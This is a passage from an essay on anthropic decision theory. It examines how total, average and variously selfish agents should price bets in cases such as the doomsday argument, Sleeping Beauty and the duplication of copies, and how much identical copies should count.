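Armstrong answers that such bets are no more counterintuitive than maximizing expected utility when the utilities are large and the probabilities very small, but many people find that counterintuitive too. If the physicists thought the larger universe had only a one in a billion chance of being real, the total utilitarian would still bet on it at odds of up to a thousand trillion to one. This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it is worth more than the money in your wallet. Tarsney says of a different case, in which tiny probabilities also dominate the decision, that such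 a comparison "serves only to categorize the problem, not to solve it". The same is true here, because ADT turns the presumptuous philosopher from a problem about evidence into one that total utilitarians already had.

The philosopher also needs to know how many others will bet as he does. Armstrong considers a universe in which some philosophers are altruistic and others are selfish. Their different values lead them to different decisions, so an altruist can't count the selfish philosophers' bets as consequences of his own policy. If the sole philosopher in the smaller universe shares his values, but only one in a thousand in the larger universe does, the odds he accepts fall by a factor of a thousand.

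### The doomsday argument

Averaging gives the philosopher sensible odds but leads to strange bets about humanity's survival. These bets reproduce the doomsday argument, which Armstrong traces to a 1983 paper by Carter and McCrea. Under SSA, you are more likely to find yourself among the first hundred billion humans if there will never be many more than that. Being among them is therefore evidence that humanity will end soon.

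Suppose there will be either one human or ten, each with probability 1/2, and you know that you are the first. If the reference class is all of humanity, your chance of being first is 1 if there is one human and 1/10 if there are ten, so your credence that there will be ten falls from 1/2 to 1/11, or about 9%. Under SIA, you first weight the ten-human world by ten, which cancels this effect and leaves your credence at 1/2.

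To turn this into a decision, Armstrong offers a choice between two coupons. Coupon X pays £1 if an event occurs that ensures humanity's survival. Coupon Y pays £1 if some unrelated event occurs that is just as likely. Let each event have probability 1/2, and let the population be ten with survival and one without it. An average utilitarian values the coupons like this:

- Coupon X pays only when there are ten people, so its pound raises the average by £0.10. It is worth ½ × 0.10 = £0.05.
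- Coupon Y is equally likely to pay in either world. Its pound raises the average by £0.10 if there are ten people and by £1 if there is one. It is worth ½ × (½ × 0.10 + ½ × 1) = £0.275.

A total utilitarian values coupons X and Y at £0.50 each. An average utilitarian values Y at five and a half times as much as X, as though she were nearly sure that humanity would not survive.

Armstrong (2017), in *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, works out what an onlooker would infer from the average utilitarian's bets after mistaking her for a total utilitarian. She values a coupon that is certain to pay £1 at £0.55 and coupon X at £0.05, so she seems to give survival a probability of 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, the same credence that SSA produced. Her bets on unrelated events look normal. For example, she values a coupon that pays £1 on an unrelated event of probability 1/2 at £0.275, and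 0.275/0.55 is 1/2. Her apparent pessimism about survival weakens if her average includes more people. With 100 bystanders who exist in both worlds, she seems to give survival a probability of 0.48, and adding them to the reference class has the same effect under SSA.

Armstrong nevertheless calls her behavior a quirk of averaging, not a forecast. She uses a probability of 1/2 throughout and prefers coupon Y because X pays only in the world with more people, where a pound raises the average less.

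The best evidence for his diagnosis is that the effect appears even when the agent knows where she is. In an earlier post, *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong imagines that each new generation multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by q, and that humanity reaches the next generation with probability p. People can use a resource now or leave it to the next generation, who will get r times as much from it. A total utilitarian waits if p × r is greater than 1. An average utilitarian also divides by the larger population, so she waits only if p × r/q is greater than 1. If p is 0.8 and q is 1.2, a total utilitarian waits if r is above 1.25, and an average utilitarian waits only if r is above 1.5. The average utilitarian seems more afraid of extinction, even though she knows which generation she belongs to and has no copies. Armstrong adds that when growth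 is less regular, linking her decision to those of other generations can make the effect larger or smaller.

The behavior can do harm even if it isn't a forecast. When a reader asked whether we should still act as though the risk were higher, Armstrong replied that a consistent average utilitarian should. She would leave less to future generations than a total utilitarian with the same beliefs, just as someone who accepted the doomsday argument might. Another reader, responding to Armstrong's *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, pointed out that the original argument updates on a person's birth rank and never mentions what that person values. The objection is fair, because Armstrong explains how an agent could act as if she believed the doomsday argument without believing it, but doesn't show what is wrong with the argument itself.

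Total utilitarians have their own doomsday argument, based on the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents life from spreading across the universe. If the filter comes after civilizations reach our stage, there are many civilizations like ours. SIA favors worlds with many observers in our situation, and Katja Grace argued that it therefore suggests the filter is still ahead of us.

Armstrong's version for ADT assigns equal probability to an early and a late filter. Suppose ours is the only civilization if the filter is early, and one of 99 if it is late. Each civilization can buy a safeguard that is worth 100 units to it if the filter is late and nothing if it is early. A civilization that considers only itself will pay up to 50 units. A total utilitarian civilization, expecting the others to choose as it does, counts 99 benefits and 99 payments if the filter is late, and one wasted payment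 if it is early. It will pay up to 99 units, as though it were 99% sure that the filter was still to come.

### What averaging costs

If the doomsday bets result only from averaging, then whether to accept them depends on whether averaging is reasonable. Two of Bostrom's other puzzles for SSA make that look doubtful. In one, a world government fears bursts of gamma rays that would hurt everyone but kill nobody. It resolves to create many people if the bursts occur, and under SSA this resolution makes the bursts seem less likely. An average utilitarian can support the plan without believing that. If the bursts lower the happiness of everyone in a population of ten by one unit, the average falls by one unit. If the government then creates 990 people who are as happy as the ten were before the bursts, the average falls by only 0.01, even though the ten suffer just as much.

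In the other puzzle, Adam and Eve want to have sex but not to conceive, and a pregnancy would lead to an enormous number of descendants. Under SSA, they can reason that they are unlikely to be the first two people in so large a population, so a pregnancy is very unlikely and they can go ahead. An average utilitarian couple also go ahead, because the harm of a pregnancy almost disappears when divided among all those descendants. One reader replied that a couple who believe they can't conceive are making a mistake, and that a theory which turns their reasoning into a preference can't account for mistakes. Armstrong accepted that the two couples are different. Both have sex, but only the couple who reason by SSA misjudge how likely a pregnancy is.

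Armstrong's average utilitarian calculates the average in each possible world and then takes the expectation, a method called *ex-post* averaging. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, show that this method can favour a choice that is worse for everyone it affects. Suppose all the winnings from Armstrong's coupons go to one person who exists in both worlds, and coupon X now pays £3 while Y still pays £1. She expects £1.50 from X and £0.50 from Y, and the choice affects nobody else. But X adds only £0.15 to the expected average, compared with £0.275 for Y, so the average utilitarian chooses Y for her.

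The effect is enormous with realistic numbers. Tarsney describes an average utilitarian who assigns a 99% chance to the universe eventually holding 10^50 beings with welfare and a 1% chance to it holding only 10^20. A given benefit raises the average 10^30 times as much in the smaller world. After weighting by probability, she should still give her act's effects in that world about 10^28 times as much weight, so they should almost entirely determine her plans even though she thinks that world is unlikely.

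The extreme case is solipsism, the view that nobody else exists. Suppose someone who maximizes expected average welfare gives solipsism one chance in a billion and otherwise believes in 10^18 beings. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others. Taking the unit raises the expected average by about 10^-9, because the average rises by a full unit if she is alone. Helping the others raises it by only about 10^-12, so she takes the unit.

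One way out is to change how an average utilitarian handles risk. Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing the expected total welfare by the expected population. The coupons don't affect the expected population, so an agent who uses this rule pays £2/3 for Beauty's coupon and values X and Y equally. The halfer odds and the apparent fear of doom therefore come from averaging within each world first, and not from caring about averages as such. But Tarsney shows that Thomas's rule can recommend an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose a fair coin decides between two states:

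| | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 person at welfare 10 | 9 people at welfare 20 | 19 |
| Option 2 | 9 people at welfare 11 | 1 person at welfare 21 | 12 |

Option 2 has the higher average on heads and on tails, yet the rule favors option 1.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes another repair that brings back a self-locating prior. It has average utilitarians set their credences by SIA. In Tarsney's example, SIA multiplies the weight of the larger world by 10^30 and averaging divides it by 10^30, so the agent is left with her original weights of 1% and 99%. A reader objected that this works only if she is certain of SIA, because if she gives even a little credence to a rule without the extra factor, the small world dominates her decisions again.

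An ADT agent can't use this correction, because it has no self-locating prior to put the factor into. To make it care about averages without planning for an almost empty universe, its designer has to change how it averages or alter its world prior.

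## What does selfishness mean for an agent that can be copied?

Impersonal, total and average agents all want the same outcomes as their copies, but selfish agents don't. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They want different things because "my" refers to a different country for each of them. Preferences that depend on words like "I", "here" or "now" are called *indexical values*.

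Armstrong eventually decided that calling an agent "selfish" doesn't determine how much she should pay for the coupon. Suppose each person in the incubator wants money only for herself and can buy the coupon, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On tails there are two winners, but each cares only about her own win. This seems to imply that she should pay up to £1/2, like an agent who averages over her copies, and Armstrong thought so at first.

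### The case for halfer odds

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, compared the selfish agent with the averaging one. If either buys at £x, she loses £x on heads and gains £(1 − x) on tails. The possible worlds are the same, and in both cases the copies must all buy or all refuse. Armstrong proposed that agents whose situations match in these ways should make the same decision, an early form of his principle of irrelevant inside details. Since the averaging agent pays up to £1/2, the selfish one should too.

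Manfred, a LessWrong user, replied that the same people could be spread over more worlds. With a second coin, heads leads either to a world with one person or to an empty world, while tails leads to one of two worlds with one person each. A selfish person still makes one bet and wins or loses alone. But the averaging agent now pays up to £2/3, because two of the three worlds with a buyer are tails worlds. Armstrong responded by limiting the principle to situations with the same number of people in each world. That rules out the counterexample, but it doesn't explain why a selfish person should care whether the other winner lives in the same world or a different one.

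Wei Dai gave a more ordinary case. Someone takes 100 people off the street and tosses a coin, then tells 99 of them the true result and one of them the opposite. A selfish person in the group hears "heads". She should presumably pay up to 99 pence for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. But suppose she averages only over the people she might be, those who heard "heads". If each ticket costs £x, they gain an average of £(1 − x) if the coin landed heads and lose £x if it landed tails, so she pays at most 50 pence, as though she had heard nothing. Armstrong answered that averaging over all 100 people brings the price back to 99 pence. That is correct, but the average then includes people she knows she isn't, and being selfish doesn't determine which of those people to include.

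Psy-Kosh's charity game also changes when the players are selfish. Manfred supposed that each decider receives the payment personally, so that saying "yea" earns a decider $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails, while "nay" earns $700 either way. Each of the ten people has a 10% chance of becoming a decider on heads and a 90% chance on tails. Before the toss, a policy of "yea" is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $455 to each person, and "nay" is worth $350. Selfish players should therefore say "yea", even though it was a mistake when there was only one donation to count. This means that selfish people who exist however the coin lands should bet on the odds they get by updating, but it is less clear what they should do if they might not have existed.

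### A gnome in each cell

Beluga, another LessWrong user, argued for a price of £2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* by adding observers who exist however the coin lands. Suppose a gnome sits in each of the incubator's two cells before the toss. If a human appears in its cell, the gnome adopts that human's goals and advises them on the coupon. A human is certain to appear in each cell on tails and has a one in two chance of appearing in any given cell on heads. A gnome that sees a human should therefore raise its probability of tails to 2/3 and advise a selfish human to pay up to £2/3. Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore this advice.

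The gnome's method goes wrong for other values. A gnome that updates and then counts both coupons tells a total utilitarian to pay up to 80 pence, which loses money on average. A third user, lackofcheese, traced the error to the gnome in the empty cell. On heads, the human in the other cell loses the price of a coupon. A total utilitarian would want the gnome to count that loss, but its calculation leaves it out. For selfish humans the calculation leaves nothing out, because a gnome in an empty cell has nobody whose money matters to it.

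For the selfish case, lackofcheese made Beluga's argument more exact. Suppose that on heads the machine picks one of the two cells at random. A person who cares only about the money in her own cell then has three possibilities to consider. There is a probability of 1/4 that the coin lands heads and the machine fills the other cell, 1/4 that it lands heads and the machine fills hers, and 1/2 that it lands tails and the machine fills both. Her expected gain from a policy of buying at £x is

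¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

which is zero at £2/3.

### Jack and Roger

By 2014 Armstrong had accepted this argument and noticed that it didn't need the gnomes. On tails, the machine creates two people, Jack and Roger. On heads, it creates only one of them. Jack doesn't care what happens in a world without him, so he does the calculation above and pays up to £2/3.

But Jack and Roger are exact copies, and Armstrong found a second line of reasoning that seemed just as selfish. On heads there is one person in a room, with certain memories and a certain character. Jack may see no real difference between a world where that person is Jack and a world where it is a perfect duplicate called Roger. If you learned that your friend was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed, you would probably go on treating them as your friend. An agent who thinks this way counts a loss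 on heads whoever suffers it, so the expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and the highest price is £1/2.

In his 2017 paper Armstrong calls these agents *physically selfish* and *psychologically selfish*, after two theories of personal identity. One theory bases identity on the continuity of a body and the other on the continuity of a mind. The agents differ in just one of the three possible worlds:

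| World | World prior | Jack's gain if physically selfish | Jack's gain if psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

Armstrong concluded that it was pointless to ask which agent is really selfish. An ordinary selfish person expects to have one future self at a time and wants that self to do well. This determines her preferences in every world where nobody is copied, and the two agents agree in all of those worlds. They disagree only when someone is copied, which the ordinary idea of selfishness doesn't cover. "Selfish" therefore describes a class of utility functions, and anyone building a selfish agent has to choose one of them.

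The class has other members too. On the *non-branching* view of identity, a person who splits into two does not survive. If Beauty holds this view, and tails means that two duplicates will replace her, then on Sunday she would plan to pay nothing for the coupon, since it pays only if she is gone. An agent could also give partial weight to people who resemble it, which would tend to put the price between £1/2 and £2/3.

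One reader agreed with most of this but thought Armstrong had given up too soon on finding a best answer. Early humans who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds might argue about the first penguin they see, but there could still be a best way to classify it. Perhaps one kind of selfishness is likewise the more natural extension of the ordinary idea. Even if so, that doesn't help an agent that has to name a price before philosophers settle the question.

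Building selfishness out of simpler attitudes does not help either. Armstrong sometimes modeled a selfish agent as half total utilitarian and half hater, so that the love and hatred for the other copy cancel. On tails, the other copy's equal gain offsets the hater's own. If the hater regards whoever exists on heads as herself, her expected gain is −½x, and mixing her equally with a total utilitarian gives a price of £1/2. If she instead enjoys the losses of the person who exists in her place, her expected gain on heads is also zero, and the mixture pays £2/3. The hater has to decide whether Roger counts as herself when he exists alone, and the two kinds of selfishness differ on the same choice.

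A physically selfish agent and a total utilitarian pay the same price, but the physically selfish agent's expected gain is half the total utilitarian's at every price. Armstrong points out that this difference matters for agents with mixed motives. For example, an agent whose utility function is the sum of a total utilitarian one and a psychologically selfish one pays up to 60 pence, while an agent that adds the physically and psychologically selfish functions pays up to about 57 pence.

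The two kinds of selfishness lead to much more different bets in the presumptuous philosopher case. Armstrong concludes in the 2017 paper that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, because he gets only one prize however many copies of him win. By Armstrong's own definitions, this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. Suppose the larger universe contains all of a trillion trillion possible philosophers, and the smaller one contains just one of them, picked at random. A physically selfish philosopher has almost no chance of existing in the smaller universe, and he doesn't care what happens there if he is absent. He will therefore risk up to a trillion trillion pounds to win one pound by betting on the larger universe. A total utilitarian can defend that bet by pointing to all the other winners, but this philosopher wants the pound for himself. Beluga admitted that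 the case could count against thirder odds for selfish agents, though he didn't think the objection was very strong.

### Has a self-locating prior come back in?

Jack's price of £2/3 depends on heads being as likely to produce him as Roger. In lackofcheese's version this is an ordinary fact about the machine, which chooses at random, and an outsider would use the same probabilities. But the incubator story doesn't usually include a second random choice. In Beluga's original version, the human always goes into cell 1 on heads. Each gnome gives itself an even chance of being in cell 1 or cell 2, which is a self-locating credence even though a gnome holds it instead of a human.

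Neither Armstrong nor lackofcheese works out what happens without the random choice, but the calculation is short. Suppose the machine always creates Jack on heads, and creates both Jack and Roger on tails. Nobody knows their own name when they wake up. Let q be the weight that a physically selfish agent gives to being Jack. On heads, the agent counts a loss only to the extent that it might be Jack. On tails it gains 1 − x whoever it is. The expected gain is

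½ × q × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x)

which is zero when x = 1/(1 + q).

| Weight on being Jack (q) | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 1 | £0.50 |
| 3/4 | £0.57 |
| 1/2 | £0.67 |
| 1/4 | £0.80 |
| 0 | £1.00 |

An agent that is sure of being Jack knows that it would exist whether the coin landed heads or tails, so it pays £1/2, while an agent that is sure of being Roger knows that the coin landed tails and will pay almost £1. The world prior and the agent's selfishness are the same in every row. Only the weight changes, and it can move the price anywhere from £1/2 to £1.

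This weight works like a self-locating prior. Suppose someone starts with credence q that she is Jack, however the coin lands, and then updates on the fact that she exists. Jack was certain to exist, but Roger had only a 1/2 chance of existing. Her credence in tails becomes ½ ÷ (½ + ½q), or 1/(1 + q), which equals the highest price in the table. If q is 1/2, her credence is 2/3, the same as SIA gives.

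We can also treat q as a value. An agent that always cares about Jack's money with weight q and Roger's with weight 1 − q will pay the same price, and it needs no opinion about which of them it is. But this agent isn't selfish, because it has a fixed concern for two particular people. If q is 1/2, its utility function is a total utilitarian's divided by two. So the physically selfish agent can avoid a self-locating weight only by becoming an altruist.

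A psychologically selfish agent doesn't need q for this bet, since she counts whoever exists on heads as herself. But she needs a weight when the two people on tails get different amounts. Dai asked Armstrong about such a bet, where the person in Room 1 can buy a ticket for £x that pays £1 on heads. On heads, the only person is in Room 1 and gains £(1 − x). On tails, the person in Room 1 loses £x and the person in Room 2 loses nothing. Armstrong valued tails at −£x/2, reasoning that the agent has a 50% chance of not having to pay. This gives a price of £2/3, and the 50% is a self-locating probability.

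Giving every copy equal weight is an assumption, and *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes a case where copies could choose differently. A person's five successors are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They spend a year in comas, and each gets food in proportion to her number. When they wake, each bets on what her number is before she can tell how heavy she has become. Because identical copies all bet alike, none of them can choose a bet that favors "me". If they want the most winnings in total, they should all bet on 1, since two of them have that number. If they care about each successor in proportion to her mass, and the one with the number 10 weighs more than twice as much as one with the number 1, they should all bet on 10. Wanting the money for oneself doesn't rule out weighting successors by mass, though mass is a strange thing to care about.

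### Learning who you are

Another of lackofcheese's objections concerned what happens when the agent learns her name. Suppose again that the machine chooses at random between Jack and Roger on heads, and that the agent will pay only £1/2 for the coupon. If she learns that she is Jack, she can rule out the world where only Roger exists. That leaves a weight of 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so she will now pay up to £2/3. The same is true if she learns that she is Roger. Before learning her name, she therefore turns down a coupon at 55 pence even though she knows that she will want it once she hears either name. If she has committed herself to refusing, she regrets it in both cases. By contrast, someone who pays in the counterfactual mugging gives up money in one world to gain more in another.

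Armstrong replied that lackofcheese's agent followed two incompatible rules. She averages over the people she might be on tails, as a halfer would, but ignores worlds where she doesn't exist, as a thirder would. Armstrong didn't think any utility function over worlds could do both. A consistent psychologically selfish Jack still counts Roger's loss in the world where only Roger exists. If Jack and Roger would react the same way to hearing their names, Jack's highest price stays at £1/2 after he hears his name.

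The reply makes the agent consistent but hard to recognize as selfish. Jack knows that he is Jack, and he turns down a 55-pence coupon because of what Roger would have lost if Roger had existed instead of him. Yet if Roger is in the next room, Jack doesn't care about him at all. When lackofcheese asked why anyone would care about a near-duplicate only in worlds where they themselves were missing, Armstrong answered that values don't need that kind of justification. He added that people might do something similar in real life. If you split in two and one successor joined a religion you thought was silly, you might decide that the other was the real you.

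Physical selfishness is incomplete too, because it doesn't specify the value of not existing. Armstrong set this value at zero, but any number would give the same answer in the coupon bet, because buying the coupon doesn't affect who exists and the value cancels out. But suppose Jack's life is worth zero to him before any payment, and a machine will create him only if it predicts that he would then hand over £1. A policy of paying gives him −1, while a policy of refusing gives him whatever value he puts on never having existed. He should therefore pay if that value is −10 and refuse if it is zero. Armstrong agreed with lackofcheese that the value matters in cases like this.

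### Why a selfish agent might rewrite itself

Selfish values can also give an agent a reason to get rid of them. In an example from the discussion of Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?*, an egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. The original egoist expects to continue as both copies, so it wants the chooser to pick the two units. But the chooser will be an egoist too, and will take the one unit. The original therefore has a reason to edit its values before the copying, if it can. Values that an agent would want to change in this way are not *reflectively consistent*.

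Dai's essay considers three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximize the reward it receives through an input channel, works like this.
- It has a fixed utility function over worlds, which contains a detailed description of the agent from the moment of its creation.
- It starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

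Only an agent with a built-in description of itself is reflectively consistent. The other two designs refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so they would have wanted to change themselves beforehand. But humans aren't born with such a description in their brains, so if they are selfish, it is probably because they are, or once were, more like one of the other two designs.

An agent that gradually stops caring about others could make itself consistent by freezing its current values. Dai thought a human might instead see the loss of concern for others as a mistake and try to rewind their values to an earlier state. But someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them or leave them alone.

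One commenter thought a selfish agent wouldn't need a detailed description of itself, because it could point to itself instead. A file offset stored in a computer's memory refers to a place on that computer's disk, and "me" could likewise refer to whoever is doing the thinking. This explains how a brain could contain selfish values without a detailed self-description, but it doesn't make those values consistent. When a selfish agent is copied, the copy's "me" refers to the copy, just as an offset copied to a second computer refers to the second computer's disk.

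Armstrong also thinks that selfishness is unstable, and that agents who can change their definition of it will want to. One of his examples is a causal decision theorist who values all its future selves but whose copies don't value one another. When it is duplicated, its successors become rivals, which is bad for the original agent. It could prevent this by adopting an updateless policy, making binding commitments, or giving its successors values that count all copies equally. But an agent that regards itself at each moment as a new person, and doesn't care about its successors, has no motive to prevent their rivalry. Armstrong notes that such an agent would also have no reason to eat, so it wouldn't survive long.

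### Is updatelessness a way of caring about copies?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a case that separates what the copies know from what they care about. An agent splits into copies A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses hers, nothing happens.

At first neither copy knows which one she is. If each gives equal weight to being A and being B, pressing is worth ½ × (−$1) + ½ × $2 = $0.50, so even a selfish copy presses. She would refuse if she gave more than 2/3 of the weight to being A, so this result also depends on a self-locating weight. Then each copy sees a letter that tells her who she is. It no longer matters what B does, and the only question left for A is whether she cares about B. If A is selfish in the usual sense, she keeps her dollar, but if she is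 updateless, she follows the policy that looked best before she saw the letter and presses.

Christiano thinks the updateless copy and the selfish one have the same beliefs, since both know that they are A. The updateless copy differs because she still cares about someone who was identical to her a moment ago and has since seen a different letter. Christiano therefore sees updatelessness largely as a matter of values or identity, and he compares an agent that loses this concern to a creature whose preferences change from day to day. Any two agents could gain by promising to value each other's welfare. Copies are unusually well placed to make that promise because they start out the same, so the fair deal is obvious. If A and B both want only to maximize happiness, they have nothing to negotiate, and A presses the button whatever letter she sees.

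If Christiano is right, an agent that chooses updatelessly has already stopped being selfish toward some of its copies, so updateless choice isn't a neutral method for working out which bets best serve selfish values. Dai made the related point in 2023 that an updateless agent's utility function ranks whole worlds, so it can't express a preference like "let it be me who gets the money". Updateless decision theory avoids the instability of indexical values by assuming that the agent has no such values.

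Christiano's two copies both exist. It may be harder to care about a copy who doesn't, such as the AI in the counterfactual mugging who would have won $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. Dai has considered an agent that cares about such copies, but less than about itself. Suppose Omega asks for $100 and would have given $101 if the coin had landed tails. A fully updateless agent pays, because the policy gains 50 cents on average. An agent that gives its copy's money even 2% less weight than its own refuses, although it would still pay if the prize were $10,000.

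DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* rejects the idea that a later self owes an earlier one anything. He follows the philosopher Brian Hedden, who treats the same person at different times as separate decision-makers. What A ought to do after she sees her letter depends on what she knows and wants then. If the agent who existed before the split could have forced her to press the button, it should have done so, and an ordinary commitment would have been enough. But intending that A will press doesn't force her to. DiGiovanni adds that some people defend views about anthropic reasoning by appealing to an earlier self's plans even when no earlier self existed. In the incubator case, for example, nobody existed before the toss to want Jack and Roger to cooperate.

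His argument limits what we can conclude from the instability of selfish values. An agent that expects to be copied and can edit itself has good reason to make its copies care about one another. But a copy that already exists, knows which copy it is and cares only about itself would gain nothing by changing. It may be unfortunate that nobody changed its values earlier, but that doesn't make the copy irrational now.

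An agent that acts before it is copied must still decide how to value gains to more than one copy. Suppose Beauty knows on Sunday that she will be replaced with two duplicates if the coin lands tails, and she arranges for them to value each other's money as much as their own. They will no longer compete, and neither needs to know which one she is. But before Beauty can tell them what to pay for the coupon, she has to decide how much better it is for both of them to gain a pound than for only one of them to.

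## How much should each copy count?

An agent can answer this with a function v(n), the *copy weight*, which is the value of an outcome when it happens to n identical copies instead of one. If Beauty buys the tails coupon at £x each time she wakes, her expected gain is

½ × v(2) × (1 − x) − ½ × v(1) × x

This is zero at a price of

x = v(2) / (v(1) + v(2))

Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so we can set v(1) to 1. If tails creates n copies instead of two, v(n) replaces v(2).

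| Copy weight | Meaning | Highest price, 2 copies on tails | Highest price, 1,000,000 copies on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(n) = n | Copies add up | £0.67 | £0.999999 |
| v(n) = √n | Each extra copy adds less | £0.59 | £0.999 |
| v(n) = 1 | Duplicates add nothing | £0.50 | £0.50 |

The top row shows the price a thirder would pay, and the bottom row shows the price a halfer would pay. SIA multiplies the prior of a world with n awakenings by n, and SSA multiplies it by 1. In the price formula, v(n) takes the place of that multiplier. The copy weight has therefore replaced the self-locating prior, but somebody still has to choose it.

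A copy weight also allows bets that neither rule recommends. If n copies count as √n, the presumptuous philosopher bets on the larger universe at a trillion to one instead of a trillion trillion to one. An agent could use different weights for gains and losses. If a second copy's gain adds nothing but its loss counts in full, Beauty buys the tails coupon only below 50 pence and sells it only above 67 pence, a pair of prices that no single credence in tails would produce.

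An agent can reach the 50-pence price in the bottom row without averaging welfare. It can add up the welfare of all the different people and count a set of duplicates as one person. It then pays 50 pence however many bystanders there are, and it doesn't make an average utilitarian's strange bets about humanity's survival. So it matters a lot whether there is any reason to think that duplicates add nothing to the total.

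### Does a duplicate add anything?

Dai's essay *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests this with a choice about simulations. Omega tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different places. The copies are deterministic and receive the same inputs, so they will stay identical until the universe ends. The organization that runs them is nearly out of money, and you can choose what it does:

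- It shuts down 99 copies and keeps one running for certain.
- It gambles its remaining money, with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

Keeping one copy is worth v(1), and the gamble is worth 0.01 × v(100). If value is proportional to the number of copies, both are worth 1 and you should be indifferent. If v(n) = √n, the gamble is worth only 0.1, and if duplicates add nothing, it is worth 0.01. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain and guesses that most people would too. Dai calls the intuition behind this preference "identical copy immortality": it hardly matters if some copies end as long as one continues. The same intuition makes it seem wasteful for an AI to fill the universe with copies of one blissful mind. Under total utilitarianism, however, every copy counts in full.

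One reader suggested that people prefer the safe option because they dislike risk. Another replied that the dislike of risk itself needs explaining. People avoid risking money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so someone who avoids risking copies must already value the last copy less than the first.

A third reader added the assumption that somebody else is running another 50 copies and will certainly keep them going. The safe option then no longer looks much better than the gamble, and the √n formula gives them nearly equal values, 7.14 and 7.12. The two options are also worth 51 each if copies add up and 1 each if duplicates add nothing. This suggests the original preference was mostly about avoiding extinction. The reader thought that turning off all 100 servers and spending the money on a good time would still be clearly worse. An agent that gives duplicates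 no value can't agree, because the other 50 copies already provide everything it wants.

Bostrom uses a similar thought to argue that duplicating a brain duplicates its experience. He calls this view Duplication, and he calls the opposing view, that two brains in the same state share a single experience, Unification. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason to avoid making it. Torturing a person would likewise cause no new pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else.

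Such copies may well exist. If the universe is infinite and random processes have some chance of producing any given brain state, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 pm, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere, and stop at 10:34, when it entered one that had. Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary scientific evidence.

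Duplication is a claim about how many experiences there are, and it doesn't settle how much they are worth. When readers pointed out Bostrom's paper, Dai asked whether two identical streams of experience might still be less than twice as valuable as one. Kent (2017) argues in *Replication Ethics* that this position is coherent. Imagine that Alice and many other 21-year-olds are dying, and that programmers can scan their brains and run the rest of their lives as isolated simulations. The programmers can run one life each for N people or run Alice's life N times, which would be cheaper because it takes only one scan. If the value of lives simply adds up, they should run Alice's life N times.

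Kent names two intuitions against this. *Replication futility* is the view that running Alice's life again adds nothing, and *replication inferiority* is the view that it adds less than running somebody else's. Repeated goods usually lose value because people tire of them, as with an eleventh orange, but Alice can't tire of lives she doesn't remember. Kent still finds a universe with a billion Alices less good than one with a billion different people, and would feel only muted gratitude for a promise to repeat an extra year of life exactly.

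Another reason Kent gives is that it seems unfair to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. This favors choosing the N different people, but it doesn't apply to Beauty's coupon, because nobody else could receive the second copy's winnings. Kent also finds no good reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another. If that is right, Beauty's successive awakenings and the incubator's simultaneous people should have the same copy weight.

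Bostrom's point about an infinite universe is a serious problem for replication futility, even for someone who accepts that there are many separate experiences. Replication futility implies that if an exact duplicate of a tortured person's life already exists elsewhere, the torture adds nothing bad. Making the weight diminish gradually doesn't help much. If total weight grows as √n and a trillion trillion copies already exist, one more adds only about half a trillionth as much as the first did. An agent could count only the copies in its own region, but choosing the region's boundary looks much like choosing a reference class. These problems don't arise if the values of copies add up, because each copy then has the same value whatever exists elsewhere.

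### Weighing copies instead of counting them

So far, the copy weight has depended on how many copies there are. Some writers instead give each copy a *measure*, a quantity that can differ between copies, and add up the measures.

One such measure comes from quantum physics. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the world. Each branch has an amplitude, and the square of its size equals the probability that physicists would ordinarily give that result. If an agent weights people by squared amplitude, branching doesn't create extra value, because a branch with a weight of 1/2 that splits evenly becomes two branches with weights of 1/4 each.

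Roko (2010), in *MWI, copies and probability*, used this picture to argue that we already care about copies of ourselves. Suppose someone throws a grenade at you that has a quantum trigger and a 50% chance of exploding, and you receive $100 if it doesn't. In one branch you are $100 richer, and in the other you die. Most people would be furious, so they seem to care about the version of themselves in the other branch. Dai replied that many people have three intuitions that can't all be right:

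- Extra copies in other quantum branches are valuable.
- Extra copies elsewhere in space are not.
- Both kinds of copy should have the same value.

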